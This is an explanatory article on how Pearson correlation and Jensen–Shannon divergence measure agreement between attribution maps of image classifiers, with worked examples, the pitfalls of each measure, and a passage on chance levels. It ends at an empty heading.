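# Measuring agreement between attribution maps with Pearson correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

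## What are attribution maps, and why compare them with each other?

An attribution map is a grid of numbers the size of an image, and each number estimates how much one pixel mattered to a neural network's prediction. Researchers compute these maps to find out what a prediction is based on. There are dozens of methods for computing them, and two methods often give quite different maps for the same image and prediction. Pearson correlation, from statistics, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, from information theory, can each summarize how similar two maps are in a single number.

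### Reading a map

An image classifier takes a picture, returns a score for every class it has learned, such as "sheep" or "cow", and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution method takes the trained classifier, one image and one class, and returns an attribution map, often called a saliency map. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the photograph, with red for high values and blue for low ones.

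For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep most strongly, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. They guessed that the training data contained few black sheep, a problem a developer could fix.

Each map is specific to one class as well as one image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Guided backpropagation, an older method, gave nearly the same map for both classes, so its maps alone did not show which animal supported which score.

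Raw attribution values can be negative, so whoever draws the heatmap has to decide whether the colours show the sign or only the size. A few pixels may also have values so extreme that the rest of the picture comes out almost black. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends capping the highest values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

### How the main method families work

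Gradient methods came first. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed how much the class score would change if each pixel's value changed by a tiny amount. This rate of change is the gradient, and its size is used as the pixel's importance. The resulting maps tend to look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's gradient can vary sharply between images that look identical to a person. To reduce the speckle, their SmoothGrad method averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

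A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, which can mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, gives the example of a model with a single input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, so the input accounts for all of it. But the curve has flattened by then, and the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034.

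*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which avoids the problem by starting from a baseline, usually an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real one. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much that pixel changed. The attributions then add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, which is the full 0.993 in the one-input example. Gradient × Input is a related method that takes less compute. It multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient at the real image alone, so it returns 0.034 in the same example. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that when black is encoded as zero and used as the baseline, both methods give a black ball on a white background zero attribution, however much the score depends on it.

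Class activation maps are built from the feature maps of an image classifier's last convolutional layer. These are small grids that each respond to some kind of pattern, such as a part of an object. GradCAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The result was only 14 by 14 cells in the older networks they studied, and enlarging it to the size of the image makes GradCAM maps look like soft blobs. ScoreCAM gets the weights without gradients. It turns each feature map into a mask over the input image, runs the network on the masked image, and uses the class score as that feature map's weight.

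Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior. The simplest is occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME hides random combinations of image patches, then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP fits the same sort of formula but weights the masked images so that, if every possible mask is used, the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. In practice there are far too many masks to try them all, so users estimate the values from a sample.

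### Why there is no answer key

All of these are sensible ways to make "how much a pixel mattered" precise, but they give different maps. To find out which is right, one would need a reference map of each pixel's real importance to the model, which normally nobody has. For example, the speckles in gradient maps may be an accident of the calculation, or the network's score may really depend on those scattered pixels, and Smilkov and colleagues concede that one cannot tell in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same trouble when they looked for an experimental test of attribution methods. When a map looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the map may be a correct picture of a network that has learned something odd.

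Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that no method is free of assumptions. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the inputs. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns all the credit to the second input, because only that input changed. The model is fully known, yet the attribution still depends on the baseline. If they are right, even someone who understood a network completely would have to decide what counts as an absent pixel before writing down its reference map.

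Large image collections already come with human-drawn outlines of the objects in them, but these are an unreliable substitute because the network may rely on different features than a person does. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, or cars by the road. A map that correctly highlighted the road would score badly against an outline of the car. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, object strongly to the practice because it grades a map by where the classifier's evidence should be, when the map is meant to show where the evidence is. If a model depends on the background, its map should reveal that flaw.

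This is the difference between faithfulness, how well a map reflects what the model's prediction depends on, and plausibility, how well it matches human expectations. Plausibility is still useful. For *Challenging the Black Box*, an earlier study of classifiers for forestry and agriculture, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) asked wood anatomists to mark the important features in 270 microscope images. The paper cautions that an expert's features are one valid way to identify the wood, and that the network may use others.

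### Deletion and Insertion

Faithfulness tests try to evaluate a map without an answer key by experimenting on the network. The best known are Deletion and Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues defined, building on work by Fong and Vedaldi. Deletion starts with the original image and removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, setting them to a constant value such as zero. After each step, it reruns the network and records the probability of the class. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the probability should drop sharply early on. The Deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better.

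Suppose a network assigns an image to its class with probability 0.9, and we remove the pixels a quarter at a time in the order given by an attribution map. With one map's ranking, the probability after each of the four steps is 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With another's, it is 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas under the two curves are about 0.21 and 0.51, so the first map scores better because its area is smaller.

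Insertion instead starts with a black or heavily blurred image and restores the original pixels, again most important first. With a good map, the probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better here.

Both tests have a known weakness. A half-blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may change because the image looks strange, regardless of how important the missing pixels are. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region inserted on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. They start Insertion from a blurred image partly to avoid such mistakes. For Deletion they keep the constant fill, because a good network can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These choices, like the number of pixels to change at each step, are reasonable but not the only ones possible.

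The tests can also contradict each other. On the wood images of Nieradzik and colleagues, Deletion ranked the plain gradient map best of five methods, with a score of 0.218 against 0.462 for GradCAM. Insertion ranked GradCAM first, at 0.990, and the gradient map last, at 0.910. The anatomists' markings scored worse than all five methods on both tests. The network may have learned features that anatomists do not use, or the tests may be poor measures of map quality. The study does not determine which explanation is right.

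### Comparing maps with each other

A prior question is whether the choice of method makes much difference at all. Answering it requires neither ground truth nor altered images. One can compute maps with several methods for the same model, image and class, then measure how similar the maps are, which is called their agreement.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared attribution maps with each other because they wanted an evaluation that would also work without annotations. They had two collections of images, one of microscope pictures of wood fibre from nine species and one of drone photographs of winter wheat and winter rye under seven fertiliser treatments. Only the wood images had expert markings. They reasoned that if all the maps roughly agree, it matters little which one a user picks, but if they disagree, one may be better than the rest and it is worth finding out which. They found only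 weak agreement in both collections, so they then used Deletion, Insertion and visual comparison with expert markings to choose among the maps.

They compared maps pixel by pixel, reasoning that attribution maps rarely have structure complex enough to require correcting shifts or colours first. For each pair of methods, they calculated a Pearson correlation and a Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over images. They then averaged each measure over all pairs and called the resulting figure "consistency". The argument for consistency concerns the choice between methods. It doesn't establish that the maps are faithful, since methods can agree on a mistake.

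### Three meanings of "consistency"

The name causes some confusion because other researchers use it for different properties. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, use it for the stability of a single method when the image changes in a way that should not matter. For example, they flip or rotate an image, or alter its contrast, and keep the cases in which the network's prediction stays the same. They then undo any flip or rotation on the new map and compare it with the map of the original image. A high score means that the method gave nearly the same explanation both times.

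Other researchers have asked whether a method's maps stay the same when a network is retrained. According to Daroya and colleagues, Fel and colleagues trained several networks, each with different images held back for testing, and expected a method to explain an image in the same way whether or not a network had been trained on it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if two networks give identical outputs for every input, their attributions should be identical too, even if training left them with different internal parameters.

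(Readers of the mathematical literature will meet yet another "consistency", a formal axiom in the survey by Sarpong and Commey. It requires that a feature's attribution must not be smaller in a model where the feature contributes at least as much, whatever other features are present.)

A method can do well on one of the three kinds of consistency and badly on another. For example, a method that returns a bright spot in the middle of every image would be useless, but its map would stay the same if the image were flipped left to right, its contrast were changed or the model were retrained. The map would match those of other methods only when they also highlighted the centre.

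## How does Pearson correlation compare two maps pixel by pixel?

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when we plot one against the other. It ranges from −1 to 1. To use it on attribution maps, we write each map as a list of pixel values, using the same pixel order for both.

Researchers who study eye movements use Pearson correlation to compare heatmaps of where people look, and much of what we know about how it behaves on images comes from them. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) tested it alongside seven other measures in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) later applied it to attribution maps in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*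 (2026) uses the same formula to compare heatmaps from GPT-4o with human gaze.

### The calculation

For two maps X and Y with the same number of pixels, the formula is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / ( √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two maps, x̄ and ȳ are the maps' mean values, and Σ means a sum over all pixels.

We first subtract each map's mean from its pixels, so a pixel becomes positive if it is brighter than the map's average and negative if it is dimmer. We then multiply the two results at each pixel. The product is positive where the pixel is on the same side of the average in both maps, and negative where it is on opposite sides. Pearson correlation, r, is the sum of these products divided by a term that measures how much the values vary within each map. This division keeps r between −1 and 1.

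The four-pixel maps X = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and Y = (0.5, 1, 0, 0) highlight the same two pixels but rank them in opposite order. Both maps have a mean of 0.375.

| Pixel | X | Y | X minus mean | Y minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.141 |

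The products add up to 0.4375. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.6875 in each map, so the bottom of the fraction is √0.6875 × √0.6875 = 0.6875. This gives r = 0.4375 / 0.6875, or about 0.64. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line formula could predict from the other, here about 40%.

### Dark pixels count as agreement

Nearly two thirds of that 0.4375 comes from pixels 3 and 4, which neither map highlights. Both maps give these pixels below-average values, and the formula counts this as agreement just as it counts shared above-average values.

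Suppose the four pixels are part of a larger image, and the other 96 pixels are zero in both maps. The means fall to 0.015, the top of the fraction becomes 0.9775 and the bottom 1.2275, so r rises to about 0.80. The highlighted pixels have not changed, and the two maps still rank a different one first. Adding more dark pixels brings r closer to 0.8 but never past it. The means shrink towards zero, so subtracting them matters less and less, and r approaches cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without the subtraction. For these two maps, cosine similarity is exactly 0.8 however many dark pixels there are.

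If we instead keep only the two highlighted pixels, r is −1, because the pixel that is above average in one map is below average in the other. The same pair of highlights can score −1, 0.64 or 0.80 depending on how many dark pixels we include.

Microscopists have run into this problem when using r to check whether two kinds of molecule occupy the same place in a cell. Lopez, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *On the pixel selection criterion*, found that when r includes every pixel, it depends on the ratio of foreground to background, which has nothing to do with whether the molecules associate. Microscopists can instead include only pixels that are bright in at least one of the two channels, or only those bright in both. The stricter rule can detect weak association, but Lopez and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judging whether the two signals occur in the same places.

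It's unclear whether attribution researchers should drop the dark pixels. If two maps both highlight a bird and leave the sky dark, their agreement about the sky is informative. But a small object leaves more shared background than one that fills the frame, so an r of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both images.

### Brightness and contrast make no difference

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves r unchanged. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the spread cancels the multiplier. This helps because raw attribution values from different methods are in different units. Nieradzik and colleagues scale every map to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing. If the scaling only shifts and stretches the values, r is the same with or without it.

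Other kinds of preparation do change r, such as smoothing a map or discarding its negative values. Squaring the values of X also changes r, even though it keeps the pixels in the same order. The Pearson correlation between X and its square is about 0.97, while a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pixels, would be exactly 1.

Statisticians define agreement more strictly than this. Vallejos (2026) explains in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* that correlation measures how closely paired values follow any straight line, while agreement measures how closely they follow the line where the two values are equal. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, from 1989, measures agreement. It equals twice the covariance (how far the two lists vary together) divided by the sum of both variances and the squared difference between the means. If we compare X with a copy a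 tenth as bright, r is 1 but Lin's coefficient is about 0.13.

Lin's coefficient is better for comparing two thermometers, because a reading of 2 degrees instead of 20 is wrong. Attribution values have no common unit like degrees, and people usually look at which regions stand out, so it seems right that Pearson correlation ignores brightness. However, this means a nearly flat map with a faint trace of a pattern gets a perfect score against a map that shows the same pattern at full contrast.

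### Missing and surplus highlights

In eye-movement research, a model's predicted heatmap is usually compared with a map of where people looked. The prediction can miss places people looked at (false negatives) or highlight places they ignored (false positives). Some measures penalize one error much more than the other. Bylinskii and colleagues found that r treats the two alike, so we cannot tell from a low score which kind of error caused it.

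One study tested the effect of missing highlights on gaze maps for 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. The researchers took the pixels with above-average values, set some of them to zero at random and compared the damaged map with the original. Pearson's r fell gradually, to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 with 25%, 50% and 75% of these pixels gone. Kullback–Leibler divergence, from which Jensen–Shannon divergence is built, scored the maps worse than chance after the first 25%.

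Pearson correlation treats the two maps equally, which suits attribution maps well because neither map is the correct one, so we have no reason to call a highlight missing from one rather than surplus in the other. Suppose one map of 100 pixels has five pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, and a second has only three of those five at 1 and the rest at 0. Then r is about 0.77, whichever map we put first.

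Swapping the two maps leaves r unchanged, but extra pixels and missing pixels can lower it by different amounts. If the second map contains all five highlights plus two more, r is about 0.84, which is higher than if it had missed two of the five.

### A few extreme pixels can decide the score

Because the formula multiplies differences from the mean, a pixel far from the mean has a disproportionate effect on r. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) took 200 pairs of numbers with an r of 0.231 and added a single pair, trying values up to five standard deviations from the mean. Depending on the added pair's values, r ranged from 0.100 to 0.312. Spearman's rank correlation started at 0.222 and stayed between 0.204 and 0.233.

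Attribution maps can have very lopsided values, and a single extreme pixel can change the correlation r substantially. Suppose two 100-pixel maps each highlight five pixels, with none in common, so that r is about −0.05. If we make one pixel that was dark in both maps ten times as bright as the highlights in both, r rises to 0.95, although the maps still disagree about all ten of the original highlights. An extreme pixel can also lower r. If two identical maps have five highlights each and we add such a pixel to only one of them, r falls from 1 to about 0.19.

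In a real map with thousands of highlighted pixels, a single pixel would have to be far more extreme to do this, but a small share of extreme pixels is enough. Vallejos added strong noise to randomly chosen pixels of an aerial photograph of a forest and correlated the result with the original. The correlation r was 0.96 with 1% of the pixels affected and 0.81 with 5%. The caps that Smilkov and colleagues recommend for displaying gradient maps would also limit the influence of extreme values on r, but the score would then depend on the chosen cap.

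Pearson's r is undefined if either map has the same value everywhere, because every difference from that map's mean is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. GradCAM can produce such a map. It sets negative values to zero, so if its weighted sum is negative everywhere, the map is zero everywhere. Anyone averaging r over many images has to decide whether to leave these cases out or count them as zero.

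### Near misses count as misses

The formula compares each pixel only with its counterpart in the other map and ignores which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would destroy any picture in them but leave r unchanged.

If one map has a bright square of 10 by 10 pixels in a dark image of 100 by 100, and a second map has the same square shifted sideways by 5 pixels, r is about 0.49. With a shift of 10 pixels, the squares no longer overlap and r is about −0.01. Moving the square to the far corner of the image gives the same −0.01, even though most people would call the 10-pixel shift a much smaller disagreement. For a vertical line one pixel wide, a sideways shift of a single pixel brings r down to about zero.

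Nieradzik and colleagues did not correct for shifts between maps. This is reasonable for two GradCAM maps, whose soft blobs still overlap after a small shift. It is harder to justify for gradient maps, because two speckled maps might highlight the same part of an object but share few bright pixels. Comparing a speckled map with a blob is similarly difficult, because each cell of a 14 by 14 GradCAM map covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A low r can therefore come from a difference in resolution as well as from a difference in which parts of the image the maps highlight.

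Earth mover's distance is the only one of the eight measures Bylinskii and colleagues studied that takes distance into account. It treats one map as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. It takes much more computation than r. If people looked at two separate places, a prediction in the empty space between them can also score better than a prediction that gets one of the two exactly right.

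### What do scores of 0 and −1 mean?

Nieradzik and colleagues describe r = 0 as "intuitively random noise" and r = −1 as an inverted map. If every pixel of two maps is an independent random number, r will be close to zero, although maps that aren't noise can also have r near zero. For random maps of 100 pixels, r is typically within about 0.1 of zero, and for 224 by 224 pixels, within about 0.004.

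Two maps with clear structure can also score near zero, so a near-zero score does not show that either map is noise. One example is the pair of 100-pixel maps that each have five pixels at 1, with none in common. Both means are 0.05. No pixel is bright in both maps, so the top of the fraction is 0 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = −0.25. The bottom is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, and r is about −0.05. One map could highlight a bird's beak and the other its tail, in which case they would mark entirely different parts of the image as important.

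Two maps can overlap and still have a correlation of exactly zero. If each map highlights ten pixels out of 100 and they share one, r is 0, because one shared pixel is what we would expect if each map's ten pixels were chosen at random.

A score of −1 does mean that one map is the inverse of the other, but most pairs of maps that highlight small regions cannot reach it. The inverse of a map with five bright pixels out of 100 has 95 bright pixels, and an attribution method that picks out small regions would not produce it. If two maps of n pixels each have k pixels at 1, the rest at 0 and no bright pixels in common, r is −k/(n − k). That is −0.05 for five pixels out of 100 and −0.33 for 25. It reaches −1 only at 50, when each map highlights exactly the half that the other leaves dark. For maps with small highlights, scores therefore range in practice from about 0 to 1, and a score near 0 can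 mean total disagreement about location. This does not affect how Nieradzik and colleagues interpret their scores, since they count everything at or below zero as low consistency.

Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps for chest X-rays with maps of where a radiologist had looked. For one network, r averaged −0.01, but two measures of overlap, both with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.82 and 0.87. They concluded that the network's maps covered the right region and were wrong only in how strongly they highlighted each part of it. That may be so, but two maps that each spread their values over most of the X-ray, with unrelated peaks and dips, would also have high overlap and almost no correlation. Someone would have to look at the maps to tell which explanation is right.

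Scores somewhat above zero can also mislead, because maps can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the image. When Bylinskii and colleagues compared gaze maps from randomly paired photographs, r averaged 0.20. A plain bright spot in the middle of the picture scored 0.38, because people tend to look at the centre of most photographs. One person's gaze map scored 0.53 against everyone else's. The figures for attribution maps will be different, but photographers also centre their subjects in the images those maps explain, so zero may be too low a baseline for chance agreement.

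## How does Jensen–Shannon divergence compare two maps?

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical, so a lower score means more agreement, the reverse of Pearson correlation. Attribution maps are not probability distributions, so researchers first convert them, using one of two methods. Both resulting scores are called JSD, but for the same two maps one can be 0.1 and the other 1.

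### From entropy to Jensen–Shannon divergence

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of something and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

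Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a distribution P with another distribution Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Two properties make it awkward for comparing attribution maps. First, it depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence of the 90% coin from the fair coin is 0.53 bits, while that of the fair coin from the 90% coin is 0.74 bits. Second, it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any outcome that is possible under P, and attribution maps can contain many zeros.

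In eye-movement research, Bylinskii and colleagues added a tiny constant to the formula to avoid infinite scores, but zeros still raised the scores a lot. Compared with the gaze map of all viewers, a map of random values had an average divergence of 2.09, while one real person's gaze map did much worse, at 6.19. One person looks at only a few places, and each place that other people looked at and this person didn't adds a large penalty, whose size depends on the constant.

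JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. If M is the average of P and Q, outcome by outcome, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Swapping P and Q only swaps the two terms, so the order no longer matters. The midpoint is zero only where both distributions are zero, and those outcomes contribute nothing, so the result is always finite. The midpoint is also at least half of P everywhere, so the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 2. Since the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, JSD can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when the two distributions have no possible outcomes in common. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a class of measures that handle zeros in this way and related them to the probability of wrongly guessing which distribution an outcome came from.

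JSD also equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions, according to *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* in the documentation for the software package infomeasure. This equivalent formula is often easier to work with. It is also the source of the name, according to dit, another information theory package, because Jensen's inequality guarantees that the difference is never negative and Shannon defined the entropy.

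We can also explain JSD with a coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws an outcome from the chosen distribution and tells us only the outcome. JSD is how much we learn, on average, about the result of the toss. If P and Q are identical, we learn nothing, and if they have no outcomes in common, we learn the result with certainty, which is 1 bit of information.

### Two ways to turn a map into probabilities

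Nieradzik and colleagues treat every pixel as a separate yes/no question. After scaling, each value lies between 0 and 1, and they read it as the probability that the pixel is important, as if a classifier had labelled it. A value of 0.7 then means a 70% chance of "important" and a 30% chance of "unimportant". They calculate the JSD between the two maps at each pixel and average the results over all pixels. We can call this per-pixel JSD. For a pixel with values x and y in the two maps, it is:

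h((x + y)/2) − ½ h(x) − ½ h(y), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here h is the entropy of a single yes/no question.

The more common approach, whole-map JSD, treats each map as one distribution over locations. We divide every pixel value by the sum of its map, so that the values add up to 1, and compare the two maps with a single JSD. In the guessing game, someone chooses a map by coin toss, picks a pixel with probability proportional to its brightness in that map, and tells us where the pixel is.

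*Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez Diaz and colleagues, 2025) used whole-map JSD on LIME maps to test whether three networks that identify people from the area around the eye rely on different parts of it. The pictures on which the networks' maps were most alike often showed people wearing glasses, which the networks had apparently learned to ignore. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) used whole-map JSD to select the test images on which maps from different models differed most. Stefani and colleagues, who also compare whole maps, enlarge coarse maps to the size of the image, set negative values to zero and stretch the rest to the range from 0 to 1 before dividing by the sum.

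Both ways of reading a map are best understood as conventions for getting a number, since neither follows from how attribution methods work, and they give different numbers. A value of 0.5 in a scaled GradCAM map means that the pixel is halfway between the map's lowest and highest values, not that it is 50% likely to be important. Treating values as shares of a total is more natural for a method such as Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to a change in the score, but some of those attributions may be negative, which shares can't be.

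### The same maps under both measures

The four-pixel maps X = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and Y = (0.5, 1, 0, 0) from the Pearson example highlight the same two pixels in opposite order.

The first pixel is 1 in one map and 0.5 in the other, so the midpoint is 0.75. The entropy of the midpoint is 0.811, and the entropies of the two values are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The difference is 0.311. The second pixel gives the same result with the maps reversed, and the two dark pixels give zero. The per-pixel JSD is the average over all four pixels, 0.623 / 4, or about 0.156.

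Whole-map JSD divides each map by its sum of 1.5, giving (⅔, ⅓, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅔, 0, 0). Their midpoint, (½, ½, 0, 0), has an entropy of 1 bit and each normalized map has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.918, or about 0.082.

The table gives these scores and the scores for some other pairs, with Pearson's r for comparison. All the values come directly from the formulas, not from published measurements.

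| Pair of maps | Pearson r | Per-pixel JSD | Whole-map JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, four pixels | 0.64 | 0.156 | 0.082 |
| X and Y with 96 dark pixels added | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.082 |
| Five highlights each in 100 pixels, none in common | −0.05 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Same five highlights, but one map has a background of 0.1 instead of 0 | 1.00 | 0.049 | 0.448 |
| A 10 by 10 square in a 100 by 100 image, shifted sideways by 5 pixels | 0.49 | 0.010 | 0.500 |

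Adding 96 dark pixels divides per-pixel JSD by 25, because the same total disagreement is spread over 100 pixels instead of four. Whole-map JSD doesn't change, because pixels that are zero in both maps have no share of either map's total. This is also an advantage over Pearson correlation, which rises as the dark area grows.

The measures differ most for the two maps with no highlighted pixels in common. Whole-map JSD is at its maximum, but per-pixel JSD is only 0.10 because the maps differ completely at ten pixels and match exactly at the other 90. By the per-pixel measure, these maps agree more closely than the four-pixel versions of X and Y, even though X and Y highlight the same pixels.

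Suppose two maps contain only zeros and ones, and each highlights k of n pixels, with s pixels highlighted in both. Per-pixel JSD is then 2(k − s)/n, the fraction of all pixels at which the maps differ. Whole-map JSD is 1 − s/k, the fraction of each map's highlights that the other lacks. Only per-pixel JSD depends on the size of the image.

Per-pixel JSD can even give an empty map a better score than a partly correct one. Suppose one map highlights five of 100 pixels. A second map that highlights two of those pixels and three wrong ones scores 0.06 against it, while a map that is zero everywhere scores 0.05 (lower is better). Whole-map JSD is undefined for an empty map because the map's values can't be scaled to sum to one. Pearson correlation is also undefined for an empty map.

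Neither version takes distance into account, and Pearson correlation doesn't either. If the square in the last row moved by 10 pixels instead of 5, whole-map JSD would reach 1, and moving the square farther would not change it.

### Faint values near zero count heavily

Per-pixel JSD gives the same difference between two maps more weight when the values are near 0 or 1 than when they are near 0.5. A pixel with values of 0.4 and 0.6 contributes about 0.029, while a pixel with values of 0 and 0.2 contributes about 0.108, nearly four times as much. A pixel with values of 0.8 and 1 also contributes about 0.108. This happens because JSD treats the values as probabilities, and the difference between "certainly not" and "one chance in five" is larger, in terms of evidence, than the difference between two nearly even chances.

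That logic is sound for real probabilities but doubtful for attribution values. An attribution of 0 often means only that the pixel had the lowest value in its map, or that the method set a negative value to zero. Someone comparing two heatmaps would hardly notice that the background is 0.1 in one and 0 in the other, but each such pixel contributes 0.052. In the fourth row of the table, this faint background contributes about half as much as putting all five highlights in different places.

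Whole-map JSD is even more sensitive to a faint background, because many dim pixels can add up to a large share of the total. In the same row, the five highlights contain all of one map's brightness but only about a third of the other's, and whole-map JSD is 0.448. Pearson correlation is still 1, because the second map's brightness values are a scaled and shifted copy of the first's.

A faint background in both maps has the opposite effect and lowers JSD. Changing every 0 to 0.1 in the two maps with no highlight in common reduces whole-map JSD from 1 to about 0.21, because most of the brightness in each map is now in the background they share. Pearson's r stays at −0.05. Stretching each map to the range from 0 to 1 before dividing by its sum, as Stefani and colleagues do, would remove a perfectly even background but not speckle, which varies from pixel to pixel.

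Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change whole-map JSD, because dividing by the sum cancels the constant. It does change per-pixel JSD. Comparing X with a copy half as bright gives a per-pixel JSD of 0.090, although the two maps have the same pattern. Scaling every map to a maximum of 1 prevents this when the maps differ only by a constant multiplier, but in other cases one extreme pixel can set the maximum and leave the rest of the map dim.

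### What score does random noise get?

Nieradzik and colleagues correctly state that their JSD lies between 0 and 1, but unrelated maps don't score near 1 or near 0.5.

Suppose every pixel in both maps is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. To find the expected per-pixel JSD, we need the average entropy of a pixel's value and the average entropy of the midpoint of two such values.

- For a single random value, the average of h(p) over the range from 0 to 1 is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits.
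- The midpoint of two random values is more likely to be near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, just as the total of two dice is more likely to be 7 than 2 or 12. Its probability density rises in a straight line from 0 at m = 0 to 2 at m = 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at m = 1. Averaging h(m) with these weights gives 5/(6 ln 2) − 1/3, or about 0.869 bits.
- The expected JSD is the difference, 1/(3 ln 2) − 1/3, or about 0.148.

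This is also a calculation, not a published result. For two such maps of an image with tens of thousands of pixels, the score would be very close to the calculated value. Whole-map JSD is also about 0.148 for large maps of this kind, because the noise is symmetric around 0.5.

So two unrelated maps score 0.148 on a scale that nominally runs to 1. The per-pixel measure approaches 1 only if one map is almost fully bright wherever the other is almost fully dark, across nearly the whole image. Real attribution methods wouldn't normally produce such a pair.

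The per-pixel JSD expected by chance depends on how bright the maps are, so 0.148 is not a general threshold. If the random values lie between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 1, the expected per-pixel JSD falls to about 0.008, even though the maps are just as unrelated. Whole-map JSD is still 0.148 because it ignores overall brightness.

With base-2 logarithms, per-pixel JSD can't exceed the sum of the two maps' means, so dark maps can't score high. Each pixel contributes at most the difference between its two values, and the average difference can't exceed the sum of the means. If both maps have a mean of 0.05, per-pixel JSD can't exceed 0.10, however badly they disagree. The maps with five highlights each and none in common reach this limit.

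Mostly dark maps therefore score low whether or not they agree. This makes the averages of 0.05 and 0.06 that Nieradzik and colleagues published difficult to interpret without knowing how bright their maps were. Comparing one pair of methods with another is also risky. Two methods that each highlight a tiny region could score better than two that produce broad, similar blobs, simply because less of the image is bright.

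Whole-map JSD has the opposite tendency. A concentrated map can differ more from another map than a diffuse one can, so the chance level again depends on the maps. If two maps each have random highlights on 5% of the pixels, the expected overlap is 5% of the highlights, and the score is about 0.95. For two maps of uniform noise, it is 0.148. The only safe way to find the chance level is to calculate the same score for maps that should not agree but are otherwise similar, such as maps from the same two methods for different images.

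### Square roots and logarithms

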